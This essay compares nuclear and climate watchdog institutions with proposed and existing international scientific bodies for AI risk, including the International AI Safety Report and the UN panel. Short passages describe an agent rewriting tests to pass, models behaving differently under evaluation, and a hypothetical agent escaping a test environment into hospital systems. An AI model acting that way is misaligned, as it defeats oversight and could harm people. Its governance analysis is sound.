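# Scientific watchdog bodies for AI risk: what a standing institution would need

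## What scientific watchdog bodies do

A scientific watchdog body is a standing organisation that tracks a danger and publishes its own judgement of how serious it is, but has no power to regulate it. The best-known example is the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the American atomic bomb programme founded in 1945. Governments later set up related bodies for radiation and climate change. Since 2023, researchers and governments have been trying to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). AI changes faster than those fields, and private companies hold most of the evidence.

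Radiation protection shows how a watchdog body differs from a regulator, an inspectorate and a campaign group, because a separate institution does each job. The watchdog, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), reviews the evidence on how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. National regulators, not UNSCEAR, set limits on exposure, and they can refuse a licence, impose a fine or close a plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear sites under agreements with states and check whether any material is missing. They have a right of entry that watchdog bodies usually lack, but they judge only whether a state has kept its agreement, not the danger as a whole. A campaign group, such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, starts from a demand and collects evidence to support it. A watchdog body should work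 from the evidence to a judgement, so it must be able to announce that a danger has shrunk.

### The founding of the Bulletin

The Bulletin grew out of two failed attempts to advise the government in private. In June 1945 a University of Chicago committee led by the physicist James Franck sent the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, a report cautioning against using the atomic bomb. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born biophysicist, wrote most of it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Leo Szilard then circulated a petition against the bomb's use, which nearly 70 colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, signed. Officials heeded neither document, according to UChicago News. The day after the bombing of Hiroshima, Szilard and others met to discuss how to inform the public.

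On 26 September 1945, scientific staff of the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. Only people who had worked on some aspect of the bomb could join, according to AIP's *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*. Under the constitution members adopted in October, the group aimed to work out what scientists thought and what responsibilities they had, and to educate the public about the problems nuclear energy would bring. Its newsletter first appeared on 10 December, edited by Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith. *Nuclear force* (Yoe 2005) describes the first issue as six mimeographed pages, paid for partly by a $10,000 gift from the university's chancellor, Robert Maynard Hutchins. Much of it was news of Senate hearings and scientists' meetings. Its larger purpose, stated in an editorial, was to persuade Americans to press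 for international control of atomic weapons.

Szilard wanted to put intensive pressure on key individuals. Rabinowitch supported this in the short run but thought that the political change the bomb required would come only through long education, which had to begin with the scientists themselves because they knew little about handling political evidence. The historian Alice Kimball Smith (1966), in *Rabinowitch Awarded Kalinga Prize*, points out that the Bulletin never tried to reach a popular audience directly. Its unpaid authors wrote much as they did for academic journals. But little else about atomic energy was in print, so reporters and commentators read the Bulletin and passed its contents on to the public. Other scientists saw their duty in similar terms. In 1946 Albert Einstein announced an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose members spoke of an "inescapable responsibility"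 to explain atomic energy to their fellow citizens (reprinted in *Once More Into the Breach*, Arms Control Today, 2021).

These people got only some of what they wanted in 1945. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists became political activists in the debate over the May-Johnson Bill, which provided for military oversight of nuclear policy. The Act that Congress passed put atomic energy under civilian control. Smith credits the scientists' lobby with helping to bring this about, but the lobby used Szilard's method, so its success is little evidence of what the Bulletin's articles achieved. International control never came. Negotiations failed, the arsenals grew, and all but a few of the people who had seemed committed to atomic education gave it up.

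After Goldsmith died in 1949, friends suggested to Rabinowitch that the Bulletin had perhaps served its purpose. He kept it going with the more modest aim of rebuilding the prewar international scientific community, and later widened its coverage to world health, food supply and population. The founders' thinking supported this, since they had expected the bomb to be, as he wrote, "only the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". Mecklin (2025), who edited the Bulletin, quotes the line in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* when explaining how the magazine came to cover climate change and AI.

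It is debatable whether the Bulletin is a watchdog in the strict sense. Kaiser and Wilson (2015), in *American scientists as public citizens*, describe it as a discussion forum, and a forum can print rival views without holding any. On the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *About us* page, its staff call it an early-warning system and deny that it is a debating society. Since 1947 it has also published its own judgement of the danger through the Doomsday Clock, on which fewer minutes to midnight mean greater danger. It has taken sides as well. Ruth Adams, then its editor, told the *Chicago Tribune* in 1984 that the Bulletin did not believe that security rests in nuclear weapons, and Yoe notes that some critics have thought its claim to be a forum for diverse opinions disingenuous. Readers who believe that deterrence keeps the peace therefore have some reason to discount its warnings.

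It has also been short of money for much of its history. The number of subscribers rose from 500 to nearly 5,000 in the first two years and peaked at 25,000 in 1987, but their payments never covered its costs. In 2003 foundations supplied almost 53 per cent of operating revenue and sales only 25 per cent. Kennette Benedict, who became executive director in 2005, told Mecklin that she once telephoned ten friends to raise about $30,000 for the next month's payroll.

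### Four other models

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) came from the same people in the same months. Local groups had formed at universities and research sites across the country, and in November 1945 veterans of the Manhattan Project created a federation, which opened a Washington headquarters early in 1946. Like the Chicago group, its founders wanted to educate the public, but they also wanted atomic energy legislation, which the FAS lists as one of its two early goals. By 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members. In *Our History*, the FAS describes itself as instrumental in securing civilian control. This is its own account of its success, but Smith's history of the lobby supports at least part of it. In 1969 the FAS ran on roughly $7,000 a year with mostly volunteer staff. From the mid-1980s professional analysts took over from the well-known scientists, and the work shifted towards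 public information.

UNSCEAR and the Pugwash Conferences both arose in response to the same nuclear test. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands, and the fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout became a diplomatic issue, and in December 1955 the UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR to deal with the scientific part of it. Fifteen states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, sent scientists. The committee collects measurements from governments, reviews published research and reports to the Assembly on radiation doses and health effects. It issued its first comprehensive report in 1958. It has left others to decide what governments should do about its findings, which probably made it easier for states that disagreed about testing to work together.

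Pugwash began with individuals. Pugwash (2014) traces its origin to a BBC programme about the Castle Bravo test, on which Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had settled in Britain, met the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In July 1955 Russell issued a manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death, calling for a conference of scientists on the danger of nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to sponsor it in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The historian Nickerson counts twenty-two scientists at the meeting in July 1957. They and their successors, from both sides of the Cold War, discussed radiation, disarmament and biological warfare away from the press, and some of them had influence with their own governments.

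It is hard to establish how much these discussions achieved. Smith, writing in 1966, had little doubt that they were an important step towards the Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and Pugwash itself traces the treaties directly back to Castle Bravo. But Smith was writing in praise of Rabinowitch, who had helped to set up the conferences, and neither account shows what the negotiators would have done without them.

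The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, after scientists met at Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss evidence that human activity was warming the climate. The panel's volunteer authors assess published research, and its member governments approve the summaries. It commissions no research of its own. In 1995, the panel concluded that the evidence pointed to "a discernible human influence on global climate". *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents that conclusion as a milestone for those who want an equivalent body for AI.

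| Body | Founder | Funder | Source of information | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1945) | Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago | A university gift at first, later mainly foundations, with sales and donors | Expert authors and open publications | Magazine, website, Doomsday Clock | Scientists, officials and reporters at first, now the general public |
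| Federation of American Scientists (1945) | Manhattan Project scientists and engineers | Members and volunteers at first, later grants | Members' technical knowledge, later open records | Briefings, analysis, counts of nuclear arsenals | Congress, officials, journalists |
| UNSCEAR (1955) | UN General Assembly | United Nations budget | Measurements from governments and published research | Scientific reports on doses and effects | Governments and radiation specialists |
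| Pugwash Conferences (1957) | Russell, Rotblat and colleagues | Cyrus Eaton at first, later other donors | What participants know and will share | Private discussions, some public statements | Scientists and the governments they advise |
| IPCC (1988) | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme | Contributions from governments and the parent organisations | Published research, mostly public and academic | Assessment reports and summaries | Governments |

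### Tracking, assessing and warning

These five bodies divide their effort among tracking, assessing and warning. Tracking means keeping a continuous record of the hazard, such as the number of warheads or the radiation dose a population receives. Assessing means judging from that record how likely and how severe the harm is, and how much confidence the judgement deserves. Warning means getting the judgement to people who can act on it while they still have time.

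No body on the list is equally good at warning, tracking and assessment. The Bulletin is the best at warning. Its website attracts roughly 600,000 readers a month, about half of them outside the United States, and people who have never heard of the magazine recognise the Clock. For tracking, it relies on researchers at the Federation, who compile the Nuclear Notebook, the Bulletin's regular count of the world's arsenals, according to the EA Forum's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* entry. A board of experts produces its assessment through discussion, a much lighter procedure than the IPCC's review of a whole scientific literature. The Federation has become good at tracking, but other people interpret its counts.

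UNSCEAR tracks and assesses within a narrow remit but hardly warns at all, and few people outside radiation protection know its name. Pugwash let scientists from enemy countries assess risks together frankly, but the privacy that made this possible also kept most of their discussions from the public, and some scientists complained that the talks reached no definitive conclusions. The IPCC has produced more thorough assessments than any of the other bodies, but it has also been the slowest. Ten years passed between the second Villach meeting and its 1995 statement that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on global climate.

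Assessment, public warning and tracking place conflicting demands on an organisation. An assessment that many governments must accept takes years and has to be carefully worded. A public warning has to be short, and it is much less useful if it arrives late. Tracking needs permanent staff and access to data, which a conference or a magazine seldom has. For AI, it might therefore be better to divide these jobs among several organisations. The article on the OECD's site describes one such plan, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, in which the UN would build consensus among governments at its own pace while another organisation reported more often on extreme risks.

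### What AI risk covers

A watchdog body for AI risk has a less clearly defined subject than one that tracks nuclear arsenals, because people use "AI risk" for at least four kinds of danger. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by having it write software for breaking into a bank. An accident is harm that nobody wanted, as when a system gives wrong medical advice or fails in a situation its designers did not foresee. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Harm to society is slower damage, for instance to employment or the reliability of public information, that can occur even when every system works as its makers intended. A single event can involve more than one of these dangers, and they leave different kinds of evidence.

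Much of the concern centres on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies increasingly sell AI agents, which plan and act over many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A person may notice a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent may have deleted files or sent a payment before anyone notices its error.

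Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. In a minor case, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. In a capable agent with wide access to computers, misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control. To detect such problems in advance, developers and outside researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. One evaluation might measure whether a model can find security flaws in software, and another how often it cheats when cheating is the easiest way to succeed. A watchdog body would use evaluations for some of the purposes for which UNSCEAR uses dose measurements, but evaluations are less dependable because a model can behave differently in a test than in use.

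Experts disagree about which of these dangers deserves the most attention. In May 2023, leading figures in the field, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), they kept it short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The linguist Emily Bender replied that such talk distracted people from what the companies were already doing, including data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of public information. A person could accept both the statement and Bender's list, but a watchdog body with a small staff would still have to decide what to measure first, which the statement does not address.

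### What any such body needs

A scientific watchdog body for AI first needs a shared theory of how AI systems lead to harm, so that its members can tell which observations should raise or lower concern. The atomic scientists had such a theory from the start. They knew how a chain reaction worked and what a bomb did to a city, so the physics was already settled when they argued about politics. AI researchers do not have that kind of settled science. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which a group of experts prepared for governments in 2024, described scientific understanding of these systems' inner workings, capabilities and effects on society as "very limited". Experts' estimates of when AI would reach particular levels of performance differed by decades, and in some cases by centuries.

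A watchdog body also needs expertise that does not depend on the industry it watches. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago could require every member to have worked on the bomb, and many of them returned to university posts after the war. In AI, researchers have instead moved towards industry. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, about 42 per cent of new AI PhDs stayed in academia in 2011, but by 2022 fewer than 20 per cent did and over 70 per cent went to industry.

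A watchdog body for AI has less public information to work with than the IPCC, which can rely on public and academic research because most climate science is done there. Companies produced 51 of the most notable AI models of 2023 and universities produced 15, and a review of the major developers found that they published almost nothing about their products' effects. Benedict told Mecklin that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "isn't a state secret", but the difference may be smaller than it sounds to outsiders because a company can withhold its test results much as a ministry can.

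Finally, the body needs people to listen to it. Franck's committee had the theory, the expertise and the secret information, and its report went to the responsible minister eight weeks before Hiroshima, but it had no effect. The Bulletin later found readers partly because reporters had so few other places to learn about atomic energy. A newcomer writing about AI won't have that advantage. It may also have to work faster than the IPCC, which was formed eight years after the first Villach meeting and took another two to publish a report. In 2024, some people in the AI industry were predicting that human-level AI could arrive within three years.

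## Choosing the mandate and the legal form

The founders of a watchdog body for AI need to settle its mandate and legal form before they recruit anyone. The mandate determines whether the body covers benefits as well as dangers, whether it may examine military systems, and whether it may recommend policies. The legal form determines who appoints and pays the experts, and who can change the text of a report before publication. The two choices affect each other because governments that must endorse a report usually want a say in what it covers.

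### Four legal forms

Scientists can set up an association, as the Chicago group did in 1945. Governments can jointly create a panel and take part in its work, as they do in the IPCC. One government can open an institute and employ the experts itself. Several governments can also commission a report and leave the writing to outside experts.

| Legal form | Speed | Legitimacy with governments | Access to developers' information | Freedom to speak |
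|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent association of scientists | Days or weeks | Low at first, and dependent on reputation | Only what developers choose to share | High, if funders do not interfere |
| Intergovernmental panel | Usually years | High, especially if governments approve the text | Mostly published research and government data | Low in an approved summary, higher in the chapters beneath it |
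| Government institute | Weeks or months | High at home, low in rival countries | The best of the four, through agreements or law | Limited by the ministry in charge |
| Expert report commissioned by states | Six months to a year | Moderate, since states back the project but not each sentence | Mostly published research | High for the chair, within the agreed scope |

An association is quick to set up because few people have to agree on its text, but it has little bargaining power. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered whether the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, could host a yearly report on advanced AI. They rated it highly for independence but noted that it often raises money project by project, and they doubted that it could consult industry from a position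 of strength.

A government institute has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Britain, the United States and several other countries have opened AI safety institutes, whose staff test advanced models and work closely with the companies that make them. Pouget and colleagues thought that the British and American institutes had recruited well. But an institute answers to its government, whose interests may change, and in 2024 only a few countries had one, mostly rich and friendly with each other. A Chinese official has no particular reason to believe an American institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and the reverse is also true.

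Intergovernmental panels differ in how much governments take part in writing their reports. In UNSCEAR, the radiation committee, governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve the reports. In the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), governments help set the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, though usually in less detail than in the IPCC. IPBES also accepts government reports and indigenous knowledge as evidence. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the UNSCEAR model would suit AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee has only thirty-one member countries and avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology. An AI panel could hardly avoid the economic benefits of AI, since many governments care more about them than about the risks.

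### How governments approve an IPCC report

The IPCC has the strictest procedure of these bodies. Its fact sheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement. Governments "accept" a long scientific report as a whole, without discussing individual sentences. They "adopt" the Synthesis Report (which draws several such reports together) section by section, and "approve" each Summary for Policymakers (the short document that most officials read) line by line.

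Governments start to influence the summary years before they approve it. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of the panel's sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes how this happens. Governments first decide whether to have a report and when it is due. They then approve an outline with chapter titles and indicative topics, and some have used this stage to keep out terms such as "fossil fuel". The authors write their drafts without governments present, but governments comment on the second draft and on the summary. Authors use these comments to find sentences that some government is likely to oppose, which can lead them to censor themselves.

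The approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence with its authors present. If nobody objects to a sentence, it stands. If a few delegations object, they meet the authors informally. If many object, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group led jointly by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The revised sentence then returns to the full session. If there is still no compromise, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

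The authors have something close to a veto over changes, though not over deletions. Every change has to be consistent with the underlying report, and the IPCC would face severe criticism if it rewrote a finding without the authors' consent. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides compromised the next day.

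This gives governments a text they find hard to disown. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership of its contents" because they had all approved the report. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that producing this politically legitimate consensus is a core function of the panel, as well as summarising the literature. Negotiators in the UN climate talks do not usually reopen findings their own governments have approved. Civil society groups have also used the summaries as evidence in court. According to De Pryck, most government comments simply make the text clearer.

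The procedure also has drawbacks, most obviously that it is slow. The sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors. Governments also control the timetable and can deadlock over it. In November 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN environmental talks, reported that the panel had again failed to agree on when its next main reports should appear. Some governments wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts.

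Another drawback is blandness. Observers of the early IPCC documented many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to steer the text towards the remaining uncertainties. In 2014 governments fought over a graph of emissions by country income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both had implications for the treaty they were then negotiating. Some authors complained afterwards that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Governments do not edit the underlying chapters line by line, so readers can often find a plainer version there, though few ministers will look for it.

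Approval also commits governments to less than Pachauri suggested. After the panel approved its 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States stated in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

An AI panel could keep the week-long session and still be much faster than the IPCC, because most of the delay comes from the scoping, drafting and review that precede it. But it would have to shorten those stages drastically, since a summary that took seven years to produce would describe AI systems that had been out of use for years.

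### Proposals for an AI body

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. With others, they proposed an international panel on AI safety. They argued that lawmakers did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it and first needed an independent expert body to tell them what AI systems could do and what was likely to come next.

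A fuller version of the idea had come out a few months earlier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions, including an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI that would assess both opportunities and risks. Four of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose products the commission would have assessed. Ho and colleagues argued that disagreement among experts about what advanced AI will do makes it harder for governments to act together. They added that some of the dangers may require international action before any harm has occurred, and that governments will not prepare for a danger without a shared account of how AI is likely to develop. A representative group of experts that reached agreement could supply that account.

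Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and nothing comparable existed on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested that the commission could stimulate the missing research through workshops and research agendas, and could write a common conceptual framework, as IPBES had done. They also worried about political influence if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, because AI risk had no established discipline with standards by which to judge them. They concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that smaller, less formal advisory panels might keep up better. Their case for the IPCC model is therefore weaker than the comparison with climate change suggests, because the IPCC's governments argue over how to summarise a large body of evidence,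 whereas an AI commission would first have had to encourage researchers to produce much of it.

Pouget and colleagues went further and argued that no single institution could do the job. Their paper, which came out of a workshop in July 2024, sets out the Carnegie and Oxford plan for dividing the work between the UN and another organisation. The case for the plan rests on a series of conflicts between things that a good assessment needs:

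- A report confined to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that are more afraid of missing the benefits, including many poorer ones but also China and France. A report on everything would take longer and give governments more to quarrel over.
- Peer review protects quality, but the newest evidence is often unpublished or belongs to companies.
- Independent scientists can write quickly and discuss uncertain futures frankly. Governments are more likely to accept a text that they helped to write, and more likely to water it down.

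Under the plan, the UN would run a process like the IPCC's, with a broad scope, a cycle of several years and governments closely involved in the drafting. A separate organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and independent academics would have the final say over its text. The hosts considered for the second report were the network of safety institutes, the International Science Council and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that already runs an AI policy observatory. None was ideal. The OECD had the strongest record of producing yearly technical reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal.

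Under this plan, the two bodies could disagree, and each government could then quote the one it preferred. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the organisations could share advisers, and that the UN could sign an agreement to use the yearly reports in its own work. But they warned that pressure to harmonise the findings could compromise the independent report. They also pointed out that a good outside report can influence the UN without any formal link. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned, did so.

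In April 2025, while diplomats were negotiating the details of a UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested how one organisation might combine independence with government involvement. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states, which would sit above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and development goals. Each group would report twice a year and could publish extra reports on urgent topics. The expert committee would combine their work into one annual report.

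The most original part of the design is the voting rule. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A single state could not hold up a sentence, as it can in the IPCC, but it could add a footnote of dissent. If all 40 states voted, changing a finding would take 27 votes. The council would also have to approve the final report, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not, so 14 states voting together could still block it. Morse and colleagues accepted this risk in exchange for a one-year cycle.

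### An "IAEA for AI"

Several public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, suggested in 2023 that the world needed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such an agency would be an inspectorate rather than a watchdog body in the sense used here, but the idea appeals to people who want a watchdog because inspectors would have a right of entry that scientists lack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends the idea in the most detail. The agency it proposes would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and states met them, and promote access to the technology. It would begin with shared evaluations by national safety institutes and only later send auditors into data centres. The IAEA also started small, with rules for research reactors and small power reactors, and had 178 member states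 by 2024.

Belfield answers three criticisms. Critics say governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. He replies that major states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will produce the missing evidence. Critics also say inspectors can count uranium but not software. He answers that inspectors could monitor the training of frontier models, because it requires enormous and visible data centres full of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Finally, critics say the IAEA has failed. He responds that it has succeeded, according to most assessments.

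The second reply is the strongest, though Belfield says that it depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge concentrations of computing power. The first is less convincing because governments would have to admit inspectors before they had the evidence meant to persuade them to do so. Belfield's solution is to make access to advanced chips conditional on joining, but China could see a chip agreement led by the United States as a way to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve that dominance.

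Hatz also found that most analyses of the IAEA model stress its limits, including the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. She still considers the comparison useful, partly because it is instructive to learn why a nuclear institution would not work for AI. One lesson is that founders who need inspection rights will probably have to wait for governments to agree on the danger, while those who only want to publish a judgement can start without that agreement.

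### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have so far created two international scientific bodies for AI, and neither is a copy of the IPCC. The first began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. With support from twenty-eight countries and the European Union, the British government commissioned a report on the state of scientific knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher at the Université de Montréal and one of the people behind the Commission on Frontier AI proposal, led it. His team presented the interim version in Seoul in May 2024, only six months after the summit. The first full edition, titled *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

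The arrangement explains much of this speed. Writers from different regions and disciplines drafted the interim report. Representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN then commented on it and could register dissent, but they could not change the text, because the rules gave the chair full editorial control. Ireland's representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". The objection appeared as a brief note of dissent, so readers could judge whether it was fair. In an IPCC session, it might have taken an afternoon to discuss and changed several paragraphs.

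State backing means less for this report than for the IPCC's, because governments supported the project and sent advisers but did not bind themselves to its findings. Pouget and colleagues listed other limits of the interim edition. It covered only general-purpose AI, which left out systems such as facial recognition, and it dealt only with risks. Few of the countries that took part were poor. The British government alone set the procedures, and its own safety institute supplied the staff, so the report depended heavily on one country's goodwill. The authors could not use confidential company data, but they did use research that had not been peer reviewed, which a stricter rule would have excluded.

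### The UN Panel

The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's Washington information centre, the advisory body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion and concluded that the discussion needed a scientific basis. Governments agreed to the panel in principle in September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.

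The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out the Panel's mandate. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and issue one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Under this rule, which follows the IPCC's practice, the Panel may describe a policy's probable effects but not recommend the policy. The members may also write briefs on particular themes. Military AI is outside their remit.

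The Assembly did not follow Oxford's design, since no council of states approves the Panel's text. The Panel's members present their findings to governments, which can comment in the Assembly up to twice a year and discuss the annual report at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against an arrangement close to this one. They feared that a process led by scientists within the UN would dilute the treatment of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments in the drafting. The Panel is independent, but its reports lack that legitimacy, so a government that dislikes one can truthfully say it never agreed to the contents.

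The resolution gives the Panel little security of funding or mandate. The Secretary-General has to staff it from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. The Assembly can also reconsider its terms of reference at the session that begins in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. The Panel therefore has some reason to avoid offending influential governments, even though none of them edits its reports.

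The UN's AI Panel met opposition when the General Assembly appointed its members. Such decisions often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed the 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had reservations about the Russian nominee.

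The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. The Panel cannot make rules or even recommend them, so no country would be ceding authority to it. Her objection is stronger as a prediction about what the Panel's reports will lead to. The IPCC does not prescribe policy either, yet litigants cite its summaries against governments. Several of the Panel's supporters said they hoped it would help build international rules.

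The vote matters because many leading frontier developers are American. Two Americans sit on the Panel, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). But they serve as individuals and cannot speak for the US government or require an American company to answer questions. China voted in favour and asked the Panel to make helping countries build their own AI capacity a core issue, which is a different concern from the dangers that worried the governments at Bletchley Park. Britain urged the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements among themselves, matters the resolution largely leaves to them.

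### A verdict in weeks, or one that 190 governments accept

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test environment and gets into a hospital's computers, and a watchdog has to judge what happened and whether it should raise concern about loss of control. A founder who wants a public verdict within four weeks would have to build a different organisation from one who wants a verdict that 190 governments accept.

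The first founder should choose an independent association or a small non-profit, with perhaps a dozen paid or retained experts who have agreed on their procedure in advance. They might spend the first week collecting the developer's statement, the hospital's account and any findings from outside researchers, and the second week drafting. In the third week the developer could correct factual errors but would have no say over the conclusions. The experts would then vote and publish the majority's view along with any dissent. None of this would need government approval, but the developer could refuse to hand over its records, and the experts might then have to publish a verdict of "we cannot tell". If they guessed instead and were wrong, they would have no treaty or ministry to help them survive the embarrassment.

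A government institute might get better records in the same four weeks, but a minister could delay publication. If the hospital and the developer were in different countries, one of the governments might also doubt the result.

The second founder needs governments to take part from the beginning. They would have to agree on the question, nominate or approve the authors, read the drafts and send delegates to approve a summary. Even for a two-page summary, 190 delegations would need instructions from their capitals, and the delegations from the developer's and the hospital's countries would have strong reasons to contest every line. A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. A narrow inquiry could be much shorter, but nothing in the IPCC's record suggests that it could finish within weeks.

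The second founder could save time by adopting the Oxford rule and letting two-thirds of governments decide. If 190 voted, 127 could adopt the verdict over the objections of the other 63. That might be a sensible way to run a panel, but it would not give the founder what they wanted, particularly if the 63 included the developer's own government.

The second founder would therefore do better to leave individual incidents alone and ask governments to approve something that changes slowly, such as a definition of loss of control and a list of facts a developer should disclose after an incident. The first founder's experts could then apply these criteria when an incident occurred. Governments could still reject the experts' verdict, but they would find it harder to object to the criteria, since they had approved them before knowing whose model they would be applied to.

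## Agreeing on a theory of what makes AI dangerous

Governments can approve a definition of loss of control without agreeing on what causes it, but the members of a watchdog body need a theory of how the harm comes about before they can decide what to count. They also need it to judge whether a rise in the count is bad news and what would reduce the danger. The older bodies started with such theories, although each theory had a large gap. For AI there are at least four rival theories, and their proponents disagree about whether the danger lies mainly in the systems, in the people who use them or in the companies that build them.

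### What the older bodies had to go on

The atomic scientists had well-established physics to work from. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a country's stock of these materials limits how many bombs it can build. The distance at which blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful reaches a little more than twice as far. Anyone who knows the number and yield of a country's warheads can estimate what it could destroy.

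Judging whether anyone would use nuclear bombs took a theory of deterrence as well as physics, and in 1945 there wasn't one. In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) finds two opposing views in books published in 1946. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces had existed to win wars and that their chief purpose now "must be to avert them". William Borden thought nuclear weapons would change strategy much less. He expected each side to spare the other's cities and aim at military bases, and he thought a country could still win a war.

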